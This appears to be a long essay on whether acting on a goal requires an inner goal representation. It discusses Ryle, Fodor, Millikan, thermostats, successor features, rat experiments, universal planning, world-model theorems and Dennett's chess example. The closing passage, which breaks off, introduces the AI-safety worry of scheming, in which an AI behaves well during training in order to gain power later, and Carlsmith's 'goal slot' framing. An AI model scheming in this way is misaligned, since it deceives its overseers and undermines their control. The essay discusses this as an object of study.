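In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor used computers to explain how a chain of readers could end. A computer has to translate a programmer's instructions into machine language before it can act on them. It doesn't have to translate machine language any further, because each formula in that language corresponds directly to a physical state of the machine, and the machine is built so that the right states follow one another. Fodor thought the nervous system could work similarly. On his view, a nerve event counts as a command to a muscle if, barring breakdowns and countercommands, it is enough to make the muscle act, so no other system has to read the command first.

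Daniel Dennett praised this idea in a review included in *Brainstorms* (1978). Tanney (2009), in *Ryle's Regress and the Philosophy of Cognitive Science*, quotes his remark that in a computer "a command to dig goes straight to the shovel", with no middleman who has to comprehend and obey it. Dennett added that the command must pass through a lot of switching machinery. We can think of parts of it as contractors and subcontractors, as long as each has a simpler job than the one above it. Eventually the jobs are so simple that we don't need to imagine an agent doing them.

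For example, an engineer can replace the map robot's planner, which looks like a clever agent that finds the best route to any room, with three parts. The first lists routes, the second adds up the corridor lengths in each, and the third keeps the smaller of two totals. The third part only has to respond to which of two numbers is larger, and a few transistors can do that.

This method fails if it splits one clever agent into two equally clever agents, because that explains nothing. Tanney takes three conditions from the psychologist Michael Dawson: each function must divide into simpler functions, the division must stop for a principled reason, and physical parts must be able to carry out the remaining functions. Fodor's little man of 1968 didn't meet the last condition, because no one could say how a physical part might do his reading.

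Logic offers a case that meets it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, a machine can draw conclusions by *modus ponens* (from "p" and "if p then q", infer "q") while responding only to the form of the symbols. It might compare the string between "if" and "then" with its other stored strings and, when it finds a match, write out whatever follows "then". Such a machine draws the conclusion that the Tortoise refuses to draw, and it needs no extra premise about its own rule. Fodor thought this showed how thinking could be both rational and mechanical, though he didn't think it explained every aspect of human rationality.

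### Representations that are ready for use

If a representation already consists of steps that a system can carry out, nothing has to work out how to apply it. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese uses this idea to defend intellectualism against an awkward example. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims. She watches a recording of herself and learns that this is how she is able to swim, but she would still drown if someone threw her in the pool. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pavese answers that knowing how to swim requires representing a way of swimming under a practical sense, which she models on computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest parts that a given system can execute, along with basic ways of combining them, so a system that represents the task this way can perform it.

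Whether a representation is practical therefore depends on the system that has it. "Turn left at the next junction" may be practical for a robot with a built-in left turn but not for one that accepts only wheel speeds. Critics suspect that the ability to execute the smallest parts is itself just know-how. That would be a serious problem for an intellectualist, but much less of one for someone who only wants to know how a representation can lead to movement. A practical sense still isn't a goal, since a system can store a program for swimming for years without ever running it.

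Ruth Millikan's proposal deals more directly with what makes a creature act. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) starts with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list. If someone is using the list to shop and the bag doesn't match it, the mistake is in what's in the bag. If the same list is an inventory of what someone has bought, a mismatch is a mistake in the list. Millikan calls the shopping list directive and the inventory descriptive. A representation is directive when its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it so that they bring about what it represents. She argues that some representations are both directive and descriptive.

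Millikan's simplest example is a hen's food call. The call describes, because it works properly only if there is food where the hen is. It also directs, because its function is to bring the chicks there to eat. Millikan assumes that the call produces a chick's movement directly, without the chick first forming a belief that there is food nearby, retrieving a desire to eat, and inferring that it should go over. She considers such representations more primitive than beliefs and desires, which are no use to an animal until it can combine them.

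The chick needs no other mechanism to work out what the hen's food call is for. But the call doesn't contain a separate goal that someone could change without changing the information about food. Human intentions, which Millikan thinks are probably pushmi-pullyu representations too, resemble stored goals more closely. An intention to take the noon train directs a traveller to the station and also describes her afternoon, so she knows not to arrange a meeting then. Millikan argues that a brain that evolved to store the same content twice would waste space. That makes her suggestion plausible, but it isn't direct evidence about brains.

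Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, objects that combining Millikan's claim with the rest of her kind of theory makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu. His objection threatens her classification more than her account of how the chick gets to the food. Another of Millikan's examples, the bee dance, indicates both where nectar is and where to fly, but one of her own notes complicates it. A bee doesn't respond to the dance if its experience has shown that there is a large body of water at the indicated spot. Other stored information can evidently block the step from the dance to the flight.

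### A thermostat set to 20 degrees

A thermostat keeps its target separate from its information about the room, so it is easy to see what each contributes. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees and the dial is at 20. The dial produces one voltage and a temperature sensor produces another. A circuit subtracts the sensor's reading m from the setting s to get d = s − m. It switches the boiler on when d is above 0.5 and off when d is below −0.5. Between those values it leaves the boiler as it was, so that the boiler doesn't keep switching on and off.

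Here d is 2, so the boiler comes on. It runs until the room is just above 20.5 degrees, stays off until the room has cooled to just below 19.5, and then starts again. If someone turns the dial to 16 while the room is still at 18 and the boiler is running, d becomes −2 and the boiler stops at once. It stays off until the room falls below 15.5.

| | Dial at 20 | Dial at 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Target (represented) | 20 | 16 |
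| Room temperature (represented) | 18 | 18 |
| Subtraction and switching rule (built in) | same | same |
| Difference | +2 | −2 |
| Boiler | on | off |

The columns differ only in the target and its consequences, and in each column the boiler's behaviour suits the target. The setting counts as a goal representation under the looser definition.

This thermostat's target is encoded in a voltage that helps to cause what the boiler does, but no part of the thermostat stores its switching rule, which is that the boiler should come on when the room is too cold. Fodor drew the same contrast using planets, which conform to Kepler's laws although nothing in a planet encodes those laws and makes it move. Putting a written copy of the switching rule inside the casing would achieve as little as Achilles did by writing C in his notebook. A digital thermostat does store its rule, as a program that a processor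 responds to, but the processor's response to each machine instruction is built in.

Ryle's regress, restated for goals, depends on the premise that applying a goal means acting on a further goal. The thermostat is a counterexample. Its circuit applies the setting by subtraction and has no second goal of applying it, so the series ends after one step. Stanley's claim that people trigger representations automatically has the same structure, but it is much harder to check in a person than in a circuit whose wires anyone can trace.

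Someone might object that the setting is just a cause, like a finger on a switch. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, distinguishes directive representations from triggers, which reliably bring about one specific behaviour. A spinal nerve cell that makes a muscle contract is a trigger, and it doesn't represent the command "contract". To be a representation, a directive state must contribute to an outcome in a way that isn't tied to any particular behaviour. By this standard, the signal that starts the boiler is a trigger. The setting has a stronger claim to be a representation, since the same 20 leads to heating in a cold room and no heating in a warm one, and could lead to cooling in a house with air conditioning. With only a boiler to switch on and off, the thermostat is perhaps a borderline case, especially as Ward thinks people attribute content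 to directive states too freely.

None of this makes the thermostat intelligent. If someone leaves a lamp next to the sensor, the boiler may stay off all night while the rest of the room gets colder. The thermostat cannot detect that the reading is wrong or look for another way to warm the room. For Ryle, being able to notice and correct mistakes was a large part of acting intelligently.

Whether the thermostat has a desire is less clear. In *So how does the mind work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker describes desires as a kind of feedback mechanism, in which an agent senses the difference between its current state and a goal state and acts to reduce it. This is much like what a thermostat does, but even if every desire is a feedback mechanism, not every feedback mechanism has to be a desire. Millikan's wish to stay dry can combine with many different beliefs, such as her belief that there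 is an umbrella in the hall closet or a belief about a bus shelter. The thermostat's setting combines with only one reading, by subtraction, and it can't lead to an open window being shut.

### Tanney's objection

Tanney argues that even if a mechanical process avoids an infinite regress, it doesn't explain what makes an action intelligent. As a child, she put a cup of milk into an oatmeal cookie mixture when the recipe specified a tablespoon, and pointing to the recipe explains what she did wrong. Rules of this kind are standards that a performance can meet or miss. A person who follows one has to consult it and apply it, and can do either badly. According to Tanney, this isn't possible for a machine that an engineer has built so that it is guaranteed to conform to the rule unless it breaks down, so if anyone follows the rule, it is the engineer.

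She also presents a dilemma about the machine's symbols. If it is only that people could interpret a voltage as "20 degrees", then the voltage explains the boiler's behaviour by itself and the interpretation is unnecessary. If something in the machine must actually interpret the voltage, then the explanation again requires a little man inside the machine. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* (2026), she applies similar reasoning to people. She writes that once a supposedly rational process has become mechanical, we should wonder whether we are still talking about thinking.

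Fodor replied in 1975 that Ryle confused two kinds of explanation. For example, there are two ways to answer the question of what makes Wheaties, an American cereal, the breakfast of champions. A conceptual answer is that a fair number of champions eat it, since that is what the slogan means. A causal answer might mention the vitamins. Both can be true. Likewise, even if Ryle is right about what it means to call an action intelligent, a psychologist could still ask what inside the person produced it.

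Tanney replies that champions may eat Wheaties because the manufacturer pays them to endorse it, in which case the vitamins are irrelevant. Similarly, analysing a penny's metal would not reveal why it can buy things. She suggests that people's beliefs fit their actions because we attribute beliefs to people to make sense of what they do. If so, there may be no mechanism in the head that explains the fit. She also accuses Fodor of moving from the modest claim that people sometimes deliberate before acting to the claim that something like deliberation is necessary for human rationality.

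That last criticism looks right. A machine that deliberates mechanically shows that such a process is possible, but not that people go through it whenever they act rationally. The example of the paid champions, however, shows only that a causal explanation can turn out to be irrelevant. To find out whether the vitamins matter, someone could stop giving them to the athletes and see how they perform. Turning the thermostat's dial is a similar test, and it shows that the setting affects what the boiler does. This is a causal result, so Tanney can accept it and still deny that it explains intelligence.

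Tanney's dilemma is harder to answer. One response is that the description "20 degrees" adds something to the voltage. It identifies what this thermostat has in common with an older one that uses a bending metal strip, and we can use it to predict where the temperature will settle in both houses. That is useful, but it doesn't supply the standard of correctness Tanney asks for. Millikan tries to supply one without an interpreter. On her theory, the function of the hen's call is to do what earlier calls did that helped such calls persist, so a call with no food nearby is a mistake even if no one judges it to be one. Tanney doubts that nature can settle what is correct independently of human practices. She has a good case about the thermostat, at least, since 20 degrees is the right target only because somebody in the house wants it.

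### What the regress forbids

A reader that must always consult something before it can respond to anything leads to an infinite regress, even if the consultation is fast or unconscious. Adding a finite number of layers does not cause this problem. For example, a heating system can have a weekly schedule, a program that reads it and a processor that runs the program, as long as the processor doesn't have to look up how to respond to its own instructions.

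A stored goal needs a mechanism that responds to it, but the mechanism doesn't have to understand the goal. It can be a subtraction or a search. A thermostat doesn't need a search because a room that is too cold always requires the same response. The correct turn for a delivery robot depends on the room it is heading for, so the steering robot needs its table and the map robot needs its search.

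## How can a system act on a goal without searching for a plan?

A delivery robot that looks up its turns in a table can take a parcel along the same route as one that searches a map, but the two robots compute different things between receiving the goal and turning the wheels. In the formulas below, s is the current situation, a is an action and g is a goal.

- Plain policy: a = π(s)
- Goal-conditioned policy: a = π(s, g)
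- Planner: a = the first action of the sequence (a₁, …, a_H) with the highest score U(s₁, …, s_H; g), where s₀ is the present situation and each later one is predicted by s_t = f(s_{t−1}, a_t)

Only the planner's formula contains f, a model that predicts the next situation from the current one and an action. U measures how well the predicted situations satisfy the goal, and H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. With three possible turns at every junction and H = 5, the map robot may have to compare 3⁵ = 243 sequences before it moves. The steering robot reads one entry in its table, no matter how far away the room is.

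A planner also follows a policy, so to find out whether a system searches, an investigator has to examine how it computes its actions or change its circumstances and see how well it adapts.

### Storing outcomes instead of actions

A table of actions needs separate entries for each goal. If the building gets a new room 21, the steering robot has no entries for it. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) describes a more flexible system. It stores the outcomes that usually follow each action, and the goal determines how much each outcome counts when the system acts.

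Suppose a simulated rat at a fork in a maze has learned that going left brings an average of 0.9 units of food and 0.1 of water, while going right brings 0.2 of food and 0.8 of water. These stored expectations are its successor features. The rat's goal is a pair of weights, one for food and one for water. To calculate the value of an action, the system multiplies each expected amount by its weight and adds the results, an operation called the dot product.

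| | Expected food | Expected water | Value when the goal is food, (1, 0) | Value when the goal is water, (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Right | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The rat goes left when its goal is food and right when its goal is water. A change of goal changes its choice immediately, without new learning. Barreto and colleagues suggest that such weights could model how food and water become more or less desirable as an animal gets hungry or thirsty.

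The method works because the goal can be separated from everything else in the calculation. Let φ₁ be the food and water the rat finds on its first step, φ₂ what it finds on its second, and so on. If the reward for each step is φ·g, the expected total is

E[φ₁·g + γφ₂·g + γ²φ₃·g + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·g

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later outcomes count for less. The bracket on the right is the successor features, written ψ. It depends on the maze and on the rat's behaviour but not on g, so the rat can learn it once and combine it with many goals. A rat that has stored only food and water still has no way to represent the goal of keeping warm. A follow-up paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), loosens the restriction by proving some guarantees for goals that the stored features can't express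 exactly. It also reports that deep networks using the method had good policies for unseen tasks almost immediately.

The rat compares left with right by their expected results, so on a generous reading it has a very small planner. But it does this without searching or working out what lies beyond the first bend, because its stored numbers already sum up what usually follows. Even comparing results is unnecessary in this maze. Going left is better when 0.9f + 0.1w is greater than 0.2f + 0.8w, where f and w are the weights on food and water, and this simplifies to f > w. An engineer could replace the stored outcomes with the rule "go left if food has the larger weight". The rat would behave as before, except perhaps when the weights were equal, but it would no longer compare results. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) likewise treats a system built on successor features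 as a policy that takes a situation and a weight vector as inputs.

### When someone blocks the corridor

Suppose someone now blocks the left corridor just past the first bend, where the rat can't see the obstacle. The rat's goal is still food, and it goes left because its outdated stored outcomes still give 0.9 for left and 0.2 for right. A planner whose map showed the obstacle would predict no food on the left, compare 0 with 0.2, and go right.

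The rat can correct its expectations through experience, though this may be slow. If each wasted trip lowered the stored food figure for the left by a tenth, it would take 15 such trips for the figure to fall below 0.2.

Stored outcomes also depend on how the rat behaved while learning them, so the full notation, ψ^π, includes the policy. Suppose the left corridor ends in a second fork, with food on one side and a large water tank on the other. A rat that learned the maze while hungry nearly always turned towards the food there, so for going left it stored 0.9 for food and 0.1 for water. Once thirsty, it goes right at the first fork for an expected 0.8 of water, even though it could go left, turn towards the tank and find water every time. Its stored values accurately reflect what used to happen after it went left, but not what would happen if it then behaved differently.

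Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem by storing a separate set of expectations for each of several policies. If the rat has also learned what follows when it goes left and then heads for water, it can score both directions under both policies and take the direction with the highest score. They prove that the result is at least as good as the best stored policy if the stored values are exact. If the values are wrong by up to ε, the result may fall short of that policy by up to 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01. Storing more policies does not help with the blocked corridor, because the method relies on the maze staying the same when the goal changes.

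### Spoiled food and changed routes

Psychologists tested how real rats respond to a changed goal long before anyone built such systems. In a 1981 experiment, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. They then put each rat off one of the two kinds by making it ill after eating it. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer produced pellets, so they couldn't learn by pressing that it led to food they now disliked. Even so, rats that had gone off the pellets they used to earn pressed less than rats that had gone off the free ones. If the rats had learned only to press whenever they saw a lever, both groups should have pressed about equally.

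Long training can remove this sensitivity. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained with 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after they were made averse to the food, while rats trained with 500 kept pressing about as much as before. Psychologists call the insensitive behaviour a habit and the sensitive behaviour goal-directed.

The lever experiment is good evidence that a rat represents the outcome of pressing and that this representation affects what it does, but it isn't evidence that the rat plans. Making the rat ill after it eats a pellet changes the weight on that pellet, and the rat at the fork shows that a system with stored outcomes can respond to a new weight at once without planning. For many years, researchers took this response as a sign that the animal also consults a model of its surroundings and works out what to do.

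Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, designed a test that can separate stored outcomes from planning. (The successor representation is an older form of successor features that stores expected visits to each situation.) In the first of their two experiments, participants watched two sequences of three pictures, each of which ended in a different reward. They then watched only the second and third pictures of each sequence, after the experimenters had swapped either the two rewards or the two final pictures. Either swap reversed which of the opening pictures led to the larger reward. Without seeing the opening pictures again in the meantime, the participants rated which one they preferred. The possible mechanisms lead to different predictions:

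| What the person relies on | After swapped rewards | After swapped routes |
|---|---|---|
| A stored value for each opening picture | Old preference | Old preference |
| Stored outcomes of each opening picture | New preference | Old preference |
| A step-by-step model, used to plan | New preference | New preference |

The analysis covered 58 people. Each played 20 games: eight with swapped rewards, eight with swapped routes, and four in which nothing changed. Their preferences shifted more after swapped rewards than after swapped routes, by 2.89 standard errors. But swapped routes still had a clear effect, shifting preferences by 9.05 standard errors more than in the unchanged games. People also took longer to answer after swapped routes.

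In the second experiment, participants moved a figure through the rooms of a castle, choosing doors on the way to a reward. The experimenters recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who hadn't learned the right choices in at least one game. The odds that someone changed their first choice were about 2.2 times as high after changed rewards as after changed routes. People may simply find new routes harder to learn than new rewards. To check this, the experimenters included a game in which the routes stayed the same, but a large new reward made a different door the best one in a later room. Stored outcomes should fail here for the same reason they misled the thirsty rat at the first fork. People did find this game harder. Their odds of switching were about 1.9 times as high after an ordinary change of rewards as in this game, which is evidence against the simpler explanation.

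Neither mechanism alone fits these results. Someone who always planned should have coped equally well with both kinds of change, while someone who relied only on stored outcomes shouldn't have responded to new routes at all. Momennejad and colleagues found that a mixture of the two fitted well. They don't claim that the planning happened at the moment of choice, since people might have replayed the new sequences in their heads beforehand and updated their stored outcomes that way. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes several ways a brain might get the flexibility of planning from the simpler machinery that learns stored predictions. So a person who adapts to a changed route may not be searching for a plan when they choose it.

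### How big would the table be?

Planning in advance saves time later, but it means preparing for situations that may never arise. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, thought this was worthwhile for a robot whose surroundings keep changing. A planner builds a universal plan beforehand that covers every situation the robot might meet. While working, the robot checks which conditions hold and reacts to them, even if someone is sabotaging its efforts. Schoppers illustrated the idea with a robot stacking blocks while a baby knocks them down.

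Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), objected that such a plan would usually be impossibly large. Suppose a robot can sense 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether each of 20 doors is open. These can occur in 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, combinations. A table listing an action for every combination under each of 100 goals would need about 105 million entries. A modern phone could easily store that many, but each additional condition doubles the table. With 40 conditions it would need about 110 trillion entries, and something would still have to work out the action for each one.

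Compressing the table doesn't generally solve the problem. Ginsberg considered replacing it with a circuit of simple logic gates and compared the number of possible plans with the number of possible circuits. With n yes-or-no sensors, there are 2ⁿ situations. Even if the only decision in each is whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans. There are far too few small circuits to represent them all, so he concluded that the number of gates needed can be expected to grow roughly as 2ⁿ.

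This result concerns arbitrary plans, which have no pattern to exploit. Defenders of universal plans relied on the fact that the tasks people give robots are not arbitrary. Ginsberg had anticipated this argument and thought they needed to show that realistic tasks do have compact plans. His test case was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", where the blocks can be arranged in more than 9! = 362,880 ways. A universal plan for this already existed, but it relied on special sensors that reported, for instance, which block the robot should move first to clear another. David Chapman's reply, *Penguins Can Make Cake* (1989), described a program called Blockhead that solves the fruitcake problem efficiently. Blockhead refutes the example but not the general result, so the dispute depends on how much structure real tasks have.

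Ginsberg accepted that an approximate plan could be right for something like a video game, where speed matters. He didn't deny that a robot could prepare for every reasonably likely event, but he worried about the unlikely ones. For example, if a baby keeps moving the first block while someone fetches the second, that person may try carrying both blocks together, or may shut the baby in the bathroom. Ginsberg doubted that anyone could write down in advance all the circumstances in which either response would be sensible.

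### Paying for the search in advance

A neural network doesn't need the enormous table because its weights define a function that gives some answer for every input, including inputs that never came up in training. The rule "go left if food has the larger weight" is a small example, since it covers infinitely many combinations of hunger and thirst with one comparison. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* describes a network that was trained on just 992 addition problems and generalised to problems outside that set. A table for adding two numbers of up to four digits would need 100 million entries, nearly as many as the table for the robot with 20 doors. The network could generalise because addition follows a pattern. It would have no such advantage on a task without a pattern, and even where a pattern exists, a network may not learn the intended one. For example, a network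 trained only on open corridors may do something useless when a corridor is closed.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge calls searching for an answer direct optimisation and using a trained network amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser works out an answer when it receives the problem, as the map robot does. An amortised optimiser has learned from a great many training problems to go straight from a problem to an answer. This spreads the computation done in training over all the occasions on which the network later acts, just as an accountant amortises the price of a machine over the years in which it is useful.

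A direct optimiser can usually do better with more time, because it can examine more options, but it has to search again for each decision. An amortised optimiser responds quickly, but its answers are only as good as what it learned. Schoppers's robot is a clear case of amortised planning, since a planner solved its problems beforehand and gave it the results. Reinforcement learning can produce an amortised optimiser without any planner. Many systems combine direct and amortised optimisation. MuZero, the game-playing program, uses a trained network to identify promising moves and a search to compare them. This partly explains how a planner gets its short list of options without planning to find them.

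Millidge also gives a reason to doubt that training will produce a planner completely separate from its goal. In a passage that *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes, he writes that full separation, with the flexibility it brings, "is expensive" because the system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal in case another goal needs it, and can't take shortcuts that work for only one task. He concludes that full separation is neither what we should expect by default nor an ideal to aim for. This is persuasive for a system with one job, such as a robot that only delivers to room 12 and has no use for a map of the far wing. It is less persuasive for a robot that serves the whole building, because general knowledge of the building helps with every delivery and the robot would otherwise need a separate shortcut for each room.

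### Does a capable agent need a model of the world?

A network trained to serve many goals may have to learn how its world works even if nobody builds in a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*. They use "world model" to mean an approximation to the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes many other uses of the term, including for video generators and simulators.

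Their theorem assumes a fairly tidy world. It has finitely many situations, each reachable from every other, and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can always observe the situation it is in. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that doesn't act randomly. Its goals can be sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach the store room, then the mail desk", or a choice between sequences. The agent must also be competent: for every such goal, its chance of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the best chance anyone could have. Given all this, an investigator who knows only how the agent responds to goals can estimate any transition probability p with an error no larger than

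√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If p is 0.5 and the agent is perfect (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and at most 0.05 when n is 201. If the agent achieves only half the best possible success rate, the error is still at most 0.14 when n is 51.

The proof works by giving the agent carefully chosen options. Suppose a sticky door opens on 35 per cent of pushes. The investigator gives a robot a goal it can meet in two ways. The robot can press a red button and then have the door open on at most k of the next 20 pushes, or press a blue button and have it open on more than k. A competent robot picks the option more likely to succeed, so it presses blue when k is small and red when k is large. A perfect robot switches to red at k = 7, because the door is more likely than not to open seven or fewer times, but not six or fewer. Seven out of 20 is 35 per cent, so the investigator learns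 how often the door opens by watching which button the robot presses as k changes.

Richens and colleagues tried the procedure on agents trained in a randomly generated world with 20 situations and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement of competence at every goal. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer sequences of subgoals. This suggests the theorem may be relevant to imperfect systems, though a world of 20 situations is very small.

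The theorem doesn't cover every system that acts on a goal. The steering robot accepts only one room at a time, and when n is 1 the theorem sets no useful limit on the error. A second theorem by the same researchers shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its action can be perfect without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. An agent needs a world model to succeed at goals with several steps.

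Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Suppose someone with unlimited time and storage filled a table, of the kind Ginsberg objected to, with the best action for every goal and every possible history. A robot that looked up its actions there would meet all the conditions of the theorem, and an investigator could extract a world model from its choices. But the robot would never predict anything or compare two courses of action. In the sticky door example, the investigator turns a pattern of button presses into a probability, whereas a planner has to use such probabilities itself before it acts. Real networks can't store a table of that size, so the theorem may make it more likely that a capable network contains machinery for prediction, but it doesn't prove this.

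*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to goal-conditioned policies that act partly at random and to agents that can't fully observe their situation. It also shows that much simpler goals, each offering a choice between two sequences, are enough for agents that don't act randomly. The extension to random behaviour requires δ to be below one half, because an agent with a looser standard could choose at random between the red and blue buttons and reveal nothing.

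In the proof for agents with limited observation, the goals have no deadline, so after its first action an agent can do as well as possible by wandering at random until it reaches the right place. Only its first choice, between the two branches of the goal, depends on knowing the probabilities. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if slow success counted for less. The goals also refer to the true situation, which the agent may never observe, so it can achieve a goal without any sign that it has. Under these conditions, an agent could be optimal on all the goals in the proof, and anyone who queried it could recover an accurate world model, without the agent ever working out a route.

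## Is an inner goal anything more than a pattern of behaviour?

An investigator can extract a world model from the choices of an agent that never uses one to plan. Similarly, an observer may be able to infer a goal from an agent's behaviour even if the agent doesn't use a representation of that goal to act. Someone who sees a delivery robot arrive at room 12 every morning can say that it is trying to get there, and will usually predict its behaviour correctly. That description might refer to a state inside the robot or only summarise what the robot does. Philosophers argued about whether descriptions of people's goals refer to inner states or summarise behaviour long before anyone asked the same about neural networks.

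### Vanity and brittle glass

Ryle held that motives are dispositions. *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* (Alvarez, 2015) examines his example of a man who boasts from vanity. Ryle thought the boast fits a general truth about the man: whenever he sees a chance of winning other people's admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. Ryle called such statements inference tickets, because anyone who has one can use it to predict and explain what the man does. He opposed the view that an impulse of vanity occurs in the man and causes the boast.

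Ryle compared motives with brittleness. We can explain why a pane of glass broke by citing an event, such as a stone hitting it at ten o'clock. We can also say that the glass was brittle, meaning that it was liable to break when struck, without referring to any event or hidden part. Unlike brittleness, vanity and pride have no standard manifestation. Ryle remarked that Jane Austen had to show her heroine's pride in a thousand different situations. Dennett, in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, adds that Ryle knew better than to try to define vanity by inputs and outputs.

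Alvarez accepts the common objection that someone can act from vanity once without being a vain person. A person's character is good evidence of their motives, but people sometimes act out of character. "He boasted from vanity" implies that the man's aim on this occasion was to win admiration and envy, and that he believed boasting might do it. Donald Davidson made a similar point in 1963, when he argued that Ryle's analysis depends on such a desire and belief. Ryle's formula includes what the man *thinks* will win admiration, so it isn't purely about behaviour.

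The objection shows that a long-term tendency can't be the whole explanation of a single boast. It doesn't show that the aim is a representation in the man's head, and Alvarez herself concludes that motives are patterns into which we fit people's goals, beliefs and actions.

The philosopher David Armstrong argued that Ryle had left out the state of a thing that must be responsible for any disposition it has, just as glass is brittle because of its molecular bonds. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson went further in 1982 and argued that this underlying state does all the causing, so the disposition itself causes nothing. Alvarez points out that philosophers still dispute whether every disposition has such a basis. The dispositions of glass and robots almost certainly have one.

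This suggests a position between Ryle and his opponents, on which a disposition to bring about an outcome has an inner basis that may or may not include a goal representation. Both robots are disposed to reach room 12, but only the steering robot's disposition has a goal representation in its basis. Even if Ryle is right about what the word "vain" means, we would still have to find out what is going on inside vain people.

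### The queen that came out early

Dennett gives an example of a useful description that matches no inner representation. A designer of chess programs complained to him that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This description helps predict how the program will play, and an opponent could exploit the tendency by harassing the queen. The program contains many explicit representations, but nothing in it amounts to an instruction to get its queen out early.

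A chess program might score a position by counting the squares its pieces can reach. A queen in the middle of an empty board can reach 27 squares, far more than any other piece, so the program will tend to move its queen forward at the first opportunity. This tendency follows from the scoring rule and the geometry of the board.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He defended intentional realism, the view that beliefs and desires are real inner states whose contents help to cause behaviour, and he accepted that on this view a content can be a cause only if something explicitly represents it. When the program works out that a move would lose a rook, that thought is an episode in its reasoning, so something in the program has to represent it. The rules it reasons by can be built in without being explicitly represented, like the thermostat's switching rule. Fodor could therefore accept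 everything Dennett said about the queen and still deny that the program has a belief or desire about getting it out early.

Fodor's main evidence for realism was how well everyday talk of beliefs and desires predicts what people do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of a stranger who phones from Arizona to invite him to lecture. They exchange a couple of sentences, and days later both men turn up at the same airport at the same time. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, replied that he had always praised the predictive power of such talk. He wanted an argument that gets from its usefulness to the existence of matching inner states, and he didn't find one. That criticism is fair, because saying that the reflex robot wants to reach room 12 predicts its behaviour very well until the door is repainted, even though the robot has no inner state that represents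 the goal.

Dennett thought realism was worth trying first. Geneticists learned a great deal by assuming that genes were discrete units spelled out in DNA, even if the details now suggest that nothing quite fits that description. Talk of discrete goals might be a similarly productive oversimplification. Dennett also asked how Fodor would classify someone who believed in inner states that have contents and cause behaviour but aren't much like ordinary beliefs and desires. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's realism requires only that inner states have contents and cause behaviour, and Fodor suspected that the everyday category of belief was too vague for science. This modest realism is the version to test on a neural network, because there is little reason to expect a network's states to closely resemble human desires.

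### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block described a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its designers have listed every string of characters that two people could type in that time, and kept only the conversations in which the machine's side is sensible. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with everything typed so far, and types the reply that comes next. The machine talks as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no intelligence, because the designers had done all the thinking.

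Suppose someone built a chess player the same way, with a table that gives a best reply to every possible course of the game. In every possible game, it would make the same moves as a program that searched perfectly for checkmate and broke ties by the same rule. The two have the same dispositions but work very differently inside, because the table machine never compares two moves and contains nothing that represents checkmate as an outcome to be reached.

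Nobody could build Block's machine. If a conversation runs to 10,000 characters and each can be any of 100, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This didn't matter to Block, who was attacking a definition of intelligence and needed only a case that was possible in principle. It matters for real networks, which can't store such a table and so have to exploit patterns. Their flexible behaviour is therefore at least some evidence about what is inside them. It is weaker evidence for a goal representation in particular, since a scoring rule like the one that brings the queen out also exploits a pattern.

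### Carlsmith's goal slot

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have taken up the dispute because of the danger of scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, writes that people who discuss this danger tend to divide an AI into a "goal slot" and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. The engine includes a model of the world, the ability to work out how to reach a goal, and other skills. If training changes what is in the slot, the engine pursues the new goal just as competently. The map robot is built like this, because its search works equally well for room 12 and room 7.

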